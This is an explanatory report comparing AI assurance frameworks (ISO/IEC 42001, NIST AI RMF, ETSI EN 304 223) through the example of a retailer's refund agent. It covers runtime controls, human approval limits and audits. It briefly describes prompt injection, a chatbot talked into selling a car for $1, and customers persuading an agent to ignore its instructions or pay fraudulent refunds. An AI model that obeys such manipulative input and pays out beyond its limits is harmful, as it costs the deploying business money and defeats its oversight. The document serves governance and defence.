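# How AI assurance frameworks divide responsibility across governance, data, models, security and operations

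## What an AI assurance framework is and how it divides responsibility

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that justifies confidence in an AI system and the people who run it. An AI assurance framework is a document or set of documents that lists what an organisation must have in place before others can reasonably trust its system, who is responsible for each item, and what evidence they must keep. Standards bodies, governments, industry groups and certification companies publish these frameworks, which differ in what they cover and whom they hold accountable when something goes wrong.

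The term "assurance" began in accountancy and later spread to cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject. The guide divides AI assurance into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks, and communicating the findings to the people who decide whether to rely on it.

### The basic terms

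Assurance always concerns a particular claim. The US standards agency NIST defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved, and adds that the grounds come from methods that generate credible evidence. For example, an assessor can test a retailer's claim that its refund software never pays out more than $200 without a person's approval, but nobody can test the claim that the software is trustworthy in general.

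A control is a specific, checkable measure that reduces a risk. It may be technical, such as a program that holds every payment above $200, or procedural, such as a manager's weekly review of approvals. Evidence is whatever shows that the control exists and works, such as a log of held payments, a test result or a signed review. The quality of evidence varies widely. For example, a written policy shows that a rule exists but is weak evidence that staff follow it.

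A baseline is a minimum set of requirements meant to apply to most organisations or systems. One definition of *control baseline* in NIST's glossary is a set of controls assembled in advance for a group with shared needs. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* contains three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and one privacy baseline that applies whatever the impact. An organisation picks the baseline that fits and then tailors it.

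An audit compares evidence with stated criteria. NIST's first definition of *audit* requires the process to be systematic, independent and documented. An audit is internal if the organisation does it or pays someone to do it on its behalf, and external if a customer or an unconnected body does it. In an illustrative case from the UK guide, an outside auditor examines a company's system for sifting job applicants and finds that the model favours people who live in a certain area. Home address can correlate with ethnicity or age, so the model may be unintentionally biased.

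ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. Another organisation can accredit a certification body, formally recognising that it operates to international standards. Accreditation is not compulsory, so two similar certificates may be based on quite different scrutiny.

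Accreditation and standards for AI assurance are still underdeveloped. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, but found that no accredited organisation had issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. Technical standards for AI were also still developing, so it was unclear what assessors should measure systems against.

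### A refund agent and the people around it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment services. For example, an online retailer might use one to handle refund requests. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the refund policy applies, and then either pays the refund or writes back to refuse it. It may pay up to $200 on its own, but a member of staff must approve anything above that. The retailer bought access to the language model inside the agent rather than training it.

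Quite a few parties touch this system:

- The model provider trains the language model and sells access to it, knowing nothing of the retailer's refund policy.
- A cloud platform hosts the model and runs the retailer's software.
- A software supplier sells the toolkit through which the model calls its tools.
- The retailer's engineers write the agent's instructions, connect it to the order database, the email system and the payment service, and test it.
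- The retailer's managers set the refund policy and the $200 limit, and accept the risk that remains.
- Customer-service staff approve the larger refunds, watch the agent at work and can switch it off.
- A payment company moves the money when the agent asks it to.
- Customers write the messages that the agent reads. Some of them will try to trick it.

If the agent pays a fraudster $5,000, any of the first seven might have prevented it, so an assurance framework has to decide beforehand which of them is responsible for preventing such a payment.

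### Three ways to divide the work

One way to divide responsibility is by subject. The UK guide covers data, models and systems, and governance in turn. It treats security as an underlying requirement, and the wider setting in which people use the system as a further thing to assure. Treating security and day-to-day operation as separate areas gives five that work well for comparing frameworks: governance, data, models, security and operations. In the retailer's case, governance includes naming the person who owns the refund agent's risks, and data includes deciding which customer records the agent may read. Testing the agent's decisions against past refund cases falls under models, and limiting its payment credentials to refunds on existing orders falls under security. Operations includes watching for a sudden rise in payouts and stopping the agent when one appears.

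A list of subjects shows the retailer what needs doing but not who should do it. Other frameworks therefore divide duties by organisation along the supply chain, with separate sets for the model provider, the cloud platform and the deployer, which is the organisation that puts the system to use (some frameworks call it the operator or customer). For example, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)'s *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) splits a system into layers and aims to identify one accountable party for each component.

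That still leaves responsibility unclear inside each company. If the rule is "The deployer must monitor the agent", the retailer's engineers, security staff and customer-service managers can each believe the duty belongs to somebody else. Dividing responsibility by team addresses this. The UK guide partly does so by asking for clear lines of responsibility, a named person responsible for data management, and a way for staff at any level to raise a concern.

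Companies draw their organisation charts differently, but most of the relevant teams perform one of three functions. People in the organisational function set policy, accept risk and name owners. Those in the model function build, adapt, test and document the model, and those in the operational function deploy, monitor, update and stop the system. In a small firm, one person may perform all three functions. When a company buys a model, the provider performs much of the model function. The buyer's engineers can test and adapt the model but cannot see how the provider trained it.

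### Responsible and accountable

In assurance, the responsible person does a task, and the accountable person answers for the result, whoever does the work. A common tool for separating these roles is the RACI matrix, named after the roles responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Consulted people give input before a decision, and informed people receive updates. New Mexico State University's *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* (2026) gives the usual rule that each task has one accountable role, though several people may share the work.

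The retailer might divide five tasks as follows.

| Task | Model provider | Organisational function | Model function | Operational function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document the base model's known weaknesses | Responsible and accountable | – | Informed | – |
| Set the $200 limit | – | Responsible and accountable | Consulted | Consulted |
| Test the agent on past refund requests before release | Consulted | Accountable | Responsible | Informed |
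| Approve single refunds above the limit | – | Accountable | – | Responsible |
| Stop and repair the agent after a wrong payment | Consulted | Informed | Responsible | Responsible and accountable |

In the testing row, the engineers run the tests, but a manager decides whether the results are good enough for release and answers for that decision. The distinction matters because if the table does not name the manager, an engineer under deadline ends up accepting a risk on the company's behalf, perhaps without noticing. Naming one accountable role does not ensure that its holder is competent or has the budget to act.

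### The cloud precedent

Suppliers and customers have divided duties this way before. When companies began renting computing over the internet instead of running their own machines, both sides needed to know who secured what. The shared responsibility model set this out in a table of each side's duties.

The division depends on how much the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare computing power and storage and runs its own software on top. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and supplies tools for building applications. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application, such as email. The table below combines the accounts in Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* and *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

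| What needs securing | Own data centre | Infrastructure as a service | Platform as a service | Software as a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Customer | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Network controls | Customer | Customer | Shared | Provider |
| Application | Customer | Customer | Customer | Provider |
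| Data, accounts and devices | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The bottom row never changes, but the NSA warns that customers often assume the provider protects more of their data than it does, and so fail to take steps that only they can take. The provider also does not have to notice when an intruder exploits a customer's own mistake.

Official guidance differs somewhat on who is accountable for cloud security. The NSA holds both the provider and the customer accountable, while New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Cloud Computing* (2019), says the customer owns every risk, even one that the provider manages day to day. These positions can both hold if accountability is assigned by task. For example, the provider is accountable for patching its servers, and the customer for choosing that provider and putting its data there. The phrase "shared accountability" doesn't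 make clear who is accountable for what unless it is tied to specific tasks.

The same three arrangements exist for AI. The retailer could buy a finished refund agent, build its own on a hosted model, or run a downloaded model on rented servers. Its share of the work grows from the first option to the third. For that reason, Microsoft, which sells finished products, advises organisations to start with them.

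### Why AI strains the model

The cloud table works because cloud platforms "do what they're told", as the NSA puts it, so a failure often leads back to a wrong setting, and that setting has an owner. A language model can produce a wrong answer even when every setting is correct, and it may answer the same request differently on different days. Microsoft also observes that user input has a high level of influence on the output of generative AI, whereas application designers once had most of that influence. The cloud table has no row for this user influence. In one case CoSAI recounts, a customer talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

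The retailer cannot inspect the model it buys, and its outside auditor may not be able to either. Assurance firms told the UK government that they often struggle to get the information they need, which can range from a system's inner workings to its documentation alone. Cloud customers have a milder version of this problem, since they usually cannot test the provider's infrastructure and rely on third-party assessments. But a data centre's certificate covers fairly stable things such as locks and patches. A test of a general-purpose model is a weaker guide to how it will handle refund requests, because the retailer's instructions and data change what it does. The refund agent also has several suppliers, each with its own contract, and CoSAI notes that hand-offs fail when nobody oversees the whole arrangement.

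AI agents that can take actions can cause losses more directly than chatbots. CoSAI describes a Canadian ruling that held an airline responsible after its chatbot made a promise that contradicted its bereavement policy and the airline refused to honour it. The airline had to pay the customer $812.02. A refund agent can send the money itself, many times over, before a member of staff has read the first message. The contract with the model provider does little to prevent this, so it matters more whether there is a control between the agent's decision and the payment service.

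Microsoft divides responsibility for AI along the same lines as for cloud services. Microsoft secures the infrastructure, the model hosting and the platform's safeguards, while customers remain accountable for how they use the AI. That includes reducing the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. This makes customers responsible for a weakness that lies partly in a model they did not build.

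### Periodic checks and live checks

Auditors check compliance with a baseline at set intervals. *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*, published by the certification company DNV, explains that an organisation must pass an initial audit of its management system to gain a certificate, and that the certification body then returns for regular audits if the organisation is to keep it. For the refund agent, an auditor might sample last quarter's refunds above $200 and check each one for an approval. If three have none, the auditor has found a real fault, but only weeks after the money was paid out.

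A runtime trust framework is a set of rules, applied while the system is operating, for what an agent may do and when to stop it. The Agentic Trust Framework, for example, governs how much freedom a single agent gets. When the refund agent proposes to pay $350, a program outside the language model compares the amount with the limit before the payment service receives the request, holds the payment and refers it to a member of staff. It then records who approved what. The check does not depend on the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot get around it by arguing.

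The two approaches depend on each other. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reviewed 24 research papers and official documents on AI agents and concluded that governance standards define obligations without specifying where in a running system to check an approval limit or how to block an unsafe action. The review relied mainly on public summaries of the ISO standards, so this finding is less certain for their detailed clauses. In the paper's worked example, which is close to the refund agent, an agent that buys supplies for a company pauses when an order exceeds a spending threshold and waits for a person to approve it.

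Some duties do not suit a live check. A program can instantly compare $350 with $200, but it cannot readily decide whether the agent treats customers fairly. Koch and Wellbrock assign the equivalent question for their purchasing agent, whether it ranks suppliers fairly, to human review and periodic audit. Even the simple check depends on people. Someone in the organisational function chose the $200 figure, someone in the model function connected the check to the payment service, and someone in the operational function has to be at work when the agent asks for approval.

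## ISO/IEC 42001: responsibility assigned through a management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Organisations that meet its requirements can ask an independent body to certify them. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the standard with US and EU rules, ISO/IEC 42001 was the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system.

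The text of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), defines a management system as the elements of an organisation that work together to set policies and objectives and to achieve them. In practice these are mostly written policies, assigned roles, regular reviews and records. The certificate covers that system, not any particular model or agent. If the retailer held a certificate, a reader could infer that it had an audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that anyone had tested the refund agent and found it safe. For this reason *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposed method for assessing AI in physical machinery, adds a separate diagnosis of the AI system itself and leaves the auditor's finding on conformity unchanged.

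The organisation also decides how much of itself the certificate covers, and it must document the boundaries of its management system. If the system covers only part of the company, "top management" means the people who run that part. For example, the retailer could certify only the team that builds its product recommendations, and the certificate would not cover refunds.

### From context to improvement

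The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow a cycle that Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* identifies as plan-do-check-act, which other management standards also use.

The cycle starts with context (clause 4). The organisation works out what its AI systems are for, who has a stake in them, which laws and contracts apply, and what role it plays. ISO/IEC's list of roles includes provider, producer, customer and partner, and one organisation can hold several. The retailer is a customer of the model provider but also a producer of the refund agent, because the standard counts developers, operators and deployers as producers. Its roles affect which requirements and controls apply to it, and to what extent.

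Clause 5 (leadership) requires top management to set an AI policy, provide resources and assign roles. Clause 6 (planning) turns that policy into decisions about risk. The organisation sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It assesses what each risk could do to the organisation, to individuals and to society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and ranks the results. It then chooses controls, and a designated manager must approve the resulting plan and accept any remaining risk. A separate impact assessment looks at how the system, including its foreseeable misuse, could affect people and society. ISO/IEC set no threshold for any of this, so the retailer decides for itself how much refund fraud it will tolerate.

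Clause 7 covers support, such as staff competence and record-keeping. Clause 8 covers operation, in which the organisation carries out its plans and reassesses its risks. Clause 9 covers evaluation, which consists of monitoring, internal audits and reviews by top management. Clause 10 covers improvement and requires the organisation to remove the cause of each nonconformity (an unmet requirement) so that it does not happen again.

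A bad outcome can occur without a nonconformity. If the refund agent pays a fraudster $5,000 because nobody connected the approval check that the retailer's own plan called for, the missing check is a nonconformity, and an auditor would expect the retailer to find and fix the cause. If the agent instead pays $180, an amount within its limit, to someone with a plausible false story, the retailer loses money but still conforms if every process worked as written.

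### Roles and authorities

Clause 5.3, the part of the standard that deals most directly with responsibility, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles and communicate them within the organisation. The clause names only two duties that must be assigned, which are ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting to top management on the system's performance.

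Neither duty concerns a specific AI system, so a compliance manager who has never seen the refund agent could hold both. The clause also does not require one accountable person for each task, as a RACI matrix would. It does pair responsibility with authority, which matters because a customer-service manager who must answer for wrong payments needs the power to switch the agent off.

Accountability for a particular system comes mainly from two other sources. The first is the manager's approval of remaining risk under clause 6, which makes a named person in the organisational function accountable for the decision to let the agent pay $200 unsupervised. The second is Annex A, the standard's list of reference controls.

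### The Annex A controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts 38 controls in Annex A, in nine groups numbered A.2 to A.10. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. The table sorts the controls into the five areas. Their titles come from NIST's crosswalk between its own AI framework and the final draft of the standard.

| Area | Annex A controls |
|---|---|
| Governance | AI policy and its review (A.2); internal roles and reporting of concerns (A.3); impact assessment (A.5); suppliers, customers and allocation of responsibilities (A.10) |
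| Data | Acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation of data (A.7) |
| Models | Objectives, requirements, design records, testing and technical documentation (most of A.6) |
| Security | No group of its own |
| Operations | Deployment, monitoring and event logs (the rest of A.6); user information and incident communication (A.8); responsible and intended use (A.9) |

The remaining group, A.4, applies across the areas. Its controls cover documenting the data, tools, computing resources and people that an AI system depends on.

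ISO/IEC 42001 has a gap in security, which is partly deliberate. NIST's framework includes an outcome on security and resilience, and the crosswalk matches it to seven controls on subjects such as roles, policy and design documentation, none of which has security in its title. ISO and IEC cover information security in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which has the same structure, and many companies will run the two together. A retailer certified only to ISO/IEC 42001 has shown much less about its security than one certified to both.

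Four of the Annex A controls divide up responsibility:

- A.3.2 covers roles inside the organisation. At the retailer, this is where somebody becomes the named owner of the refund agent.
- A.10.2 covers the allocation of duties between organisations. In Aviso Consultancy's *Allocating responsibilities*, the wording requires the organisation to divide responsibilities across the AI system's life cycle among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties.
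- A.10.3 covers suppliers. NIST matches it to outcomes on third-party risk, including a fallback for when a supplier's AI system or data fails.
- A.10.4 covers customers. NIST matches it to outcomes on gathering and using feedback from people outside the team that built the system.

These controls require the retailer to allocate duties but do not prescribe how. For example, A.10.2 does not determine whether the model provider or the retailer should deal with prompt injection. A small retailer buying from a large provider will probably have to accept the split in the provider's standard contract, and can then record that split as its allocation.

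### The statement of applicability

An organisation must work out which controls its risks call for, then compare them with the 38 in Annex A to check that it has left out nothing necessary. It may exclude any of the 38 that it does not need, either altogether or only for certain AI systems, and it may add controls of its own. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.

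This freedom makes sense because a control critical to a lender's credit-scoring model may be irrelevant to a team that uses AI only to search internal documents, as SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from a compliance software company, points out. But according to SureCloud, auditors read the statement closely and treat an exclusion without a credible reason as a finding against the organisation.

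Two certified retailers may therefore have quite different controls. One might log every action its agent takes, while the other has persuaded its auditor that weekly totals are enough. The certificate does not show this difference, so a business customer should also ask for the scope and the statement of applicability. It may not get them, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". Some other schemes, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry, publish companies' answers.

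### What an auditor would ask the retailer for

The table shows the main evidence an auditor might request for the refund agent. The owners are examples, since the standard leaves that choice to the retailer.

| Document or record | What it should show | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and roles (clause 4) | The refund agent is inside the management system | Compliance manager |
| AI policy (5.2) | What the retailer commits itself to when it uses AI | Chief executive |
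| Risk assessment (6.1.2) | Fraud, prompt injection and wrongly refused refunds, each with a level of risk | Head of refunds |
| Risk treatment plan (6.1.3) | The $200 limit, and a signature accepting the remaining risk | Finance director |
| Statement of applicability (6.1.3) | Which controls apply to the agent, and why | Compliance manager |
| Impact assessment (6.1.4) | What happens to customers whom the agent wrongly refuses | Head of customer service |
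| Test results (A.6) | How the agent handled past refund requests before release | Lead engineer |
| Event logs (A.6) | Payments held, and who approved them | Customer-service manager |
| Allocation of duties (A.10) | What the model provider, software supplier and payment company each do | Purchasing manager |
| Internal audit and corrective actions (9.2, 10.2) | Faults found, their causes and the repairs | An auditor from outside the refund team |

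The documents are most useful when the auditor follows one risk through all of them. In this case, the risk assessment lists payments to fraudsters, the treatment plan requires human approval for payments above $200, and the statement of applicability includes event logging. The logs should therefore contain an approval for every payment above $200, and a missing approval shows that the retailer is not following its plan.

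This method is weaker at judging whether the plan was good. The retailer might enforce its limit with a program that blocks the payment, or with a sentence in the agent's instructions asking it to check with staff first. A customer could talk the agent out of following the written instruction. Both could still appear in the treatment plan as controls, because ISO/IEC define a control broadly as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and note that it "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". An auditor who mainly checks paperwork might not question the written instruction, though one who understands language models would.

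### Who checks the certifiers

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the competence of auditors. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Certification bodies follow it when they audit against ISO/IEC 42001, and accreditation bodies use it to assess them. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that certification bodies' staff need specific competence criteria because the market for these certificates is new.

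ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for auditors, came some time after the first audits. Accredited certification began in 2024–2025, according to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications that use language models, so some early certificates probably predate ISO/IEC 42006. Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A buyer can reasonably ask whether an accredited body issued the certificate and whether its auditors now follow ISO/IEC 42006.

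A certificate has limited legal force. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains that under the EU AI Act, a system is presumed compliant if it meets "harmonised" standards, which the EU lists in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The European standards body CEN adopted ISO/IEC's text unchanged as a European Standard in March 2026, but listing in the Official Journal is a separate step. Elsewhere, a certificate can serve as evidence of due care if somebody sues. In the textbook's example, a medical software company's certificate satisfies a distributor's contract, but it cannot settle in court whether the company's system should have scheduled a patient's test by itself.

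### Uptake and effects

Evidence on adoption is limited, as *LAAF* acknowledges, and the nearest figures concern AI governance in general. In 2025 research by BSI (2026), 24% of business leaders reported having an AI governance programme, and 47% said that formal processes controlled AI use. BSI sells certification, so it has an interest in reporting a gap, but the figures suggest that most companies would have to build much of the management system before an auditor could examine it.

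Companies that already use other ISO management systems have less to build when they adopt ISO/IEC 42001. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics firm, applied the standard to an AI assistant for its staff. The firm began by mapping the requirements to its existing management systems, and reused many of its information security processes. Such reuse makes adoption cheaper, though it may also encourage a firm to treat AI as one more item on an existing checklist.

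The reported benefits are mostly organisational. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for scoring AI risk, cites one study in logistics and one in a clinical setting that found gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented the standard. Customers may trust a certified firm more simply because it is certified. These findings do not show whether certified firms' AI systems make fewer harmful mistakes.

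### NIST's framework: outcomes without a certificate

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, covers many of the same topics but is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. It has four functions: Govern (policies, roles and culture), Map (the system's context and possible impacts), Measure (testing and tracking) and Manage (deciding what to do about the risks). Each function consists of outcomes, which are statements that should be true of a well-run organisation. One outcome under Govern is that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. One under Manage is that somebody has determined whether development or deployment should go ahead.

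Some of these outcomes concern the AI system more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Under Measure, an organisation should demonstrate that a system is safe before deployment, that its remaining risk is within tolerance and that it can fail safely. The crosswalk pairs this outcome with the ISO/IEC requirements on risk assessment, testing, monitoring and event logs, activities that might reveal whether a system is safe. NIST's goal is therefore more demanding, but no auditor has to confirm that anyone has reached it. The retailer could use NIST's outcomes to decide what its controls should achieve, and ISO/IEC 42001 to show outsiders that it manages those controls.

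Neither framework was written mainly for agents, and NIST began separate work on agents in early 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February, sets out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular sectors, including finance, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The announcement promised guidelines in the following months but contained no requirements that the retailer could apply. The identity work is directly relevant to the refund agent, which needs its own credentials so that a log can show whether the agent or an employee made a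 payment.

### What the frameworks leave to the running system

A common objection to both frameworks, raised by Koch and Wellbrock, is that they set obligations without specifying checks for a running system. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful controls at runtime. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) raises a similar problem with evidence, that a certified organisation may be unable to say what a given AI output was based on.

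In clause 6.1.2, ISO/IEC ask for the consequences, likelihood and level of each risk, whatever kind of system creates it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies one provision aimed at agents, a requirement in this clause to consider a system's "degree of autonomy" when assessing risk, but that phrase does not appear there. A careful assessor would certainly consider how much the refund agent can do unsupervised, though the clause does not specifically mention it.

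The usual reply is that a management standard serves a different purpose. According to its introduction, ISO/IEC 42001 avoids specific guidance on management processes so that organisations can combine it with other frameworks and their own experience. Koch accepts this division of labour and warns that turning a duty such as fairness into an automatic rule would oversimplify it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), one of several designs for controlling agents at runtime, likewise presents itself as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001.

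The reply is a fair defence of the standard, but it does not help a customer who takes the certificate as proof that the agent is under control. The customer will not find that proof in public information either. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Forty clearly described how an agent reaches its tools, but only six clearly described where a person or policy could step in, two how to recover from a wrong action, and one how an affected person could challenge it. The researchers chose documents rich in technical detail, and they measured only what was public, so companies may have controls they do not disclose. The retailer's auditor can see internal records, but will look for a block on large payments chiefly because the retailer's own risk plan calls for one.

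## ETSI EN 304 223: security duties for developers, operators and data custodians

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most security requirements to other standards. EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), fills part of that gap with baseline security requirements for AI. ETSI is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as European Standards Organisations. It assigns most duties to particular kinds of organisation, such as the developer of a system or the company that deploys it, whereas ISO and IEC let each organisation divide up the work itself.

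ETSI's standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers AI systems in general, including generative AI. It is not meant for academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them.

### From a British code to a European Standard

The standard began as British policy. In May 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on a draft code with 12 principles. The consultation received 123 responses, and 80% of respondents supported the plan to publish a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard, according to the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. Officials then added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and revised the roles. They also commissioned an implementation guide because respondents mainly wanted more help applying the code, according to slides from the British NCSC's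 *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. The UK government published the resulting *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025.

ETSI published its own version that April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It contains 13 principles and 72 "trackable" items, by ETSI's (2025) count. To become a European Standard, the text then went through a formal approval procedure from September to December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that the procedure involved the national standards bodies of over 30 European countries.

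The provisions barely changed between the British code and the European Standard. ETSI broadened one role to include maintenance and added notes on the EU AI Act. One definition still refers to "the voluntary Code", a leftover from the British document.

ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not make the standard law. The UK government promised to update its own code to mirror ETSI's text, but its web page for the code listed no update as of May 2026.

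### The five roles

| Role | Who holds it | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those who create or adapt an AI model or system | The model provider, and the retailer, whose engineers build the agent |
| System Operators | Organisations that deploy or maintain an AI system, including contractors that do this for others | The retailer |
| Data Custodians | Those who control data permissions and integrity, or set policies for using data | The retailer for customer records, and the model provider for training data |
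| End-users | Employees and consumers who use the system | Customer-service staff and customers |
| Affected Entities | People and technologies that the system affects indirectly | A person whose stolen card paid for an order |

ETSI defines Affected Entities as those "not directly affected" by AI systems, which could literally include entities that a system doesn't affect at all. The table is based on the assumption that ETSI meant entities affected indirectly.

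One organisation can hold several roles, and the retailer holds three. Cloud platforms have no role of their own, though ETSI recommends that contracts with them support compliance. A company that resells models or components without developing or deploying them is probably outside the scope of the British code.

### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

ETSI groups the principles into five phases of a system's life and notes whom most of them "primarily" apply to.

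| Phase | Principle | Primarily applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | System Operators, Developers, Data Custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance | System Operators, Developers |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, System Operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, System Operators |
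| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, System Operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, System Operators |
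| Deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | No role named |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, System Operators |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, System Operators |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, System Operators |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the detailed provisions often divide the work differently. For example, Principle 10 lists no primary role, yet all five of its provisions assign tasks to System Operators.

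The column is least reliable for Data Custodians. Principles 1, 5 and 7 list them, but the provisions under Principle 1 address organisations in general, and those under Principle 7 never mention Data Custodians. The only duty they hold alone, to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data, is under Principle 2, which does not list them. In a summary of the British code, the law firm Lewis Silkin assigns every duty to Developers, System Operators or both, and treats Data Custodians as people to involve.

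In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The next table counts a provision as a requirement if it contains at least one "shall".

| Who has to act | Requirements | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | 10 | 10 |
| System Operators alone | 9 | 3 |
| Data Custodians alone | 1 | 0 |
| Developers and System Operators jointly | 15 | 8 |
| Developers and System Operators, each with a separate step | 4 | 0 |
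| Three or more roles | 4 | 0 |
| No role named | 6 | 2 |
| **Total** | **49** | **23** |

Half of the provisions that apply only to Developers are recommendations, compared with a quarter of those that apply only to System Operators. An operator's requirement can therefore depend on something that a developer is only recommended to do. For example, System Operators must test a system before deploying it, "with support from Developers", but ETSI only recommends that Developers share their own test findings. The retailer could make sharing those findings a requirement in its contract with the model provider, if it has enough bargaining power.

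### Three hand-offs

Under provision 5.1.3-2, System Operators must be told about threats that a Developer cannot resolve, so that they can include them in their own threat modelling (working out how an attacker might exploit a system). They must then tell End-users. Prompt injection is an example because the model provider can reduce it but probably not eliminate it. Once the retailer knows about the weakness, another provision requires it to apply controls in line with its risk tolerance and their cost, so in practice the retailer bears the remaining risk.

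The duty to warn End-users fits the refund agent badly, because its End-users include customers who will try to trick it. ETSI recommends that the warning describe the risks in detail but does not require it, so a retailer could sensibly give the details to its staff and tell customers much less.

Provision 5.1.4-4 of ETSI EN 304 223 recommends that Developers verify that they have built in the security controls the Data Custodian specified. For example, if the retailer's data manager decides that the agent may read orders but not stored card numbers, an engineer should check that the agent's database account cannot read the card table.

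This is the weakest of the three hand-offs. The check is optional, and no provision clearly requires the Data Custodian to specify any controls. Developers must include Data Custodians in discussions about a system's data needs, but only when both belong to the same organisation. If the retailer hired a contractor to build the agent, the retailer's data manager would have no right under the standard to join those discussions.

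**Patches (5.4.1-1).** Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and notify System Operators, who must deliver the updates to End-users. Both steps are requirements and each has a named party, so it is fairly easy to work out who failed if a patch never arrives. The provision sets no deadline.

The provision works better for ordinary software than for a hosted model. A model provider can change the model on its own servers, so the retailer has nothing to install, and the new version may handle refund requests differently. ETSI recommends that Developers retest after major updates and help operators evaluate model changes, for instance by giving them early access. Neither is required, so the retailer may learn of a change only when it notices unusual refunds.

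### What joint duties do to accountability

Developers and System Operators jointly hold 23 provisions, nearly a third of the total. Many of these give each party a separate duty. For example, both must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, but each can write its own, and an assessor can check the two policies separately.

Other joint duties make both parties responsible for a single result, such as ensuring that a system can withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2). Suppose a customer's message persuades the refund agent to pay $180 for an order that never existed. The model provider can argue that the retailer should have checked the order number with ordinary software before paying. The retailer can reply that the model should have resisted the message. Each has a reasonable case under the standard, and neither is solely accountable for the loss. The standard is even less specific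 about human oversight. It requires "Developers and/or System Operators" to build the technical measures that support it, so if nobody builds them, it is unclear which party has failed to conform.

Writing duties this way makes sense because the same standard has to work for a company that trains its own fraud detector and for a shop that rents a chatbot, and no fixed division would suit both. Resistance to attack also depends on both the model and the software around it. Naming both parties at least stops a model provider from treating security as entirely the customer's problem. But the parties still need to agree who does what, which ETSI does not require. CoSAI avoids this problem by making one party accountable for each component.

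ETSI also says little about responsibility within a company, noting only that senior leaders have responsibilities for protecting staff and infrastructure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), it requires model providers to allocate four internal responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

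### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

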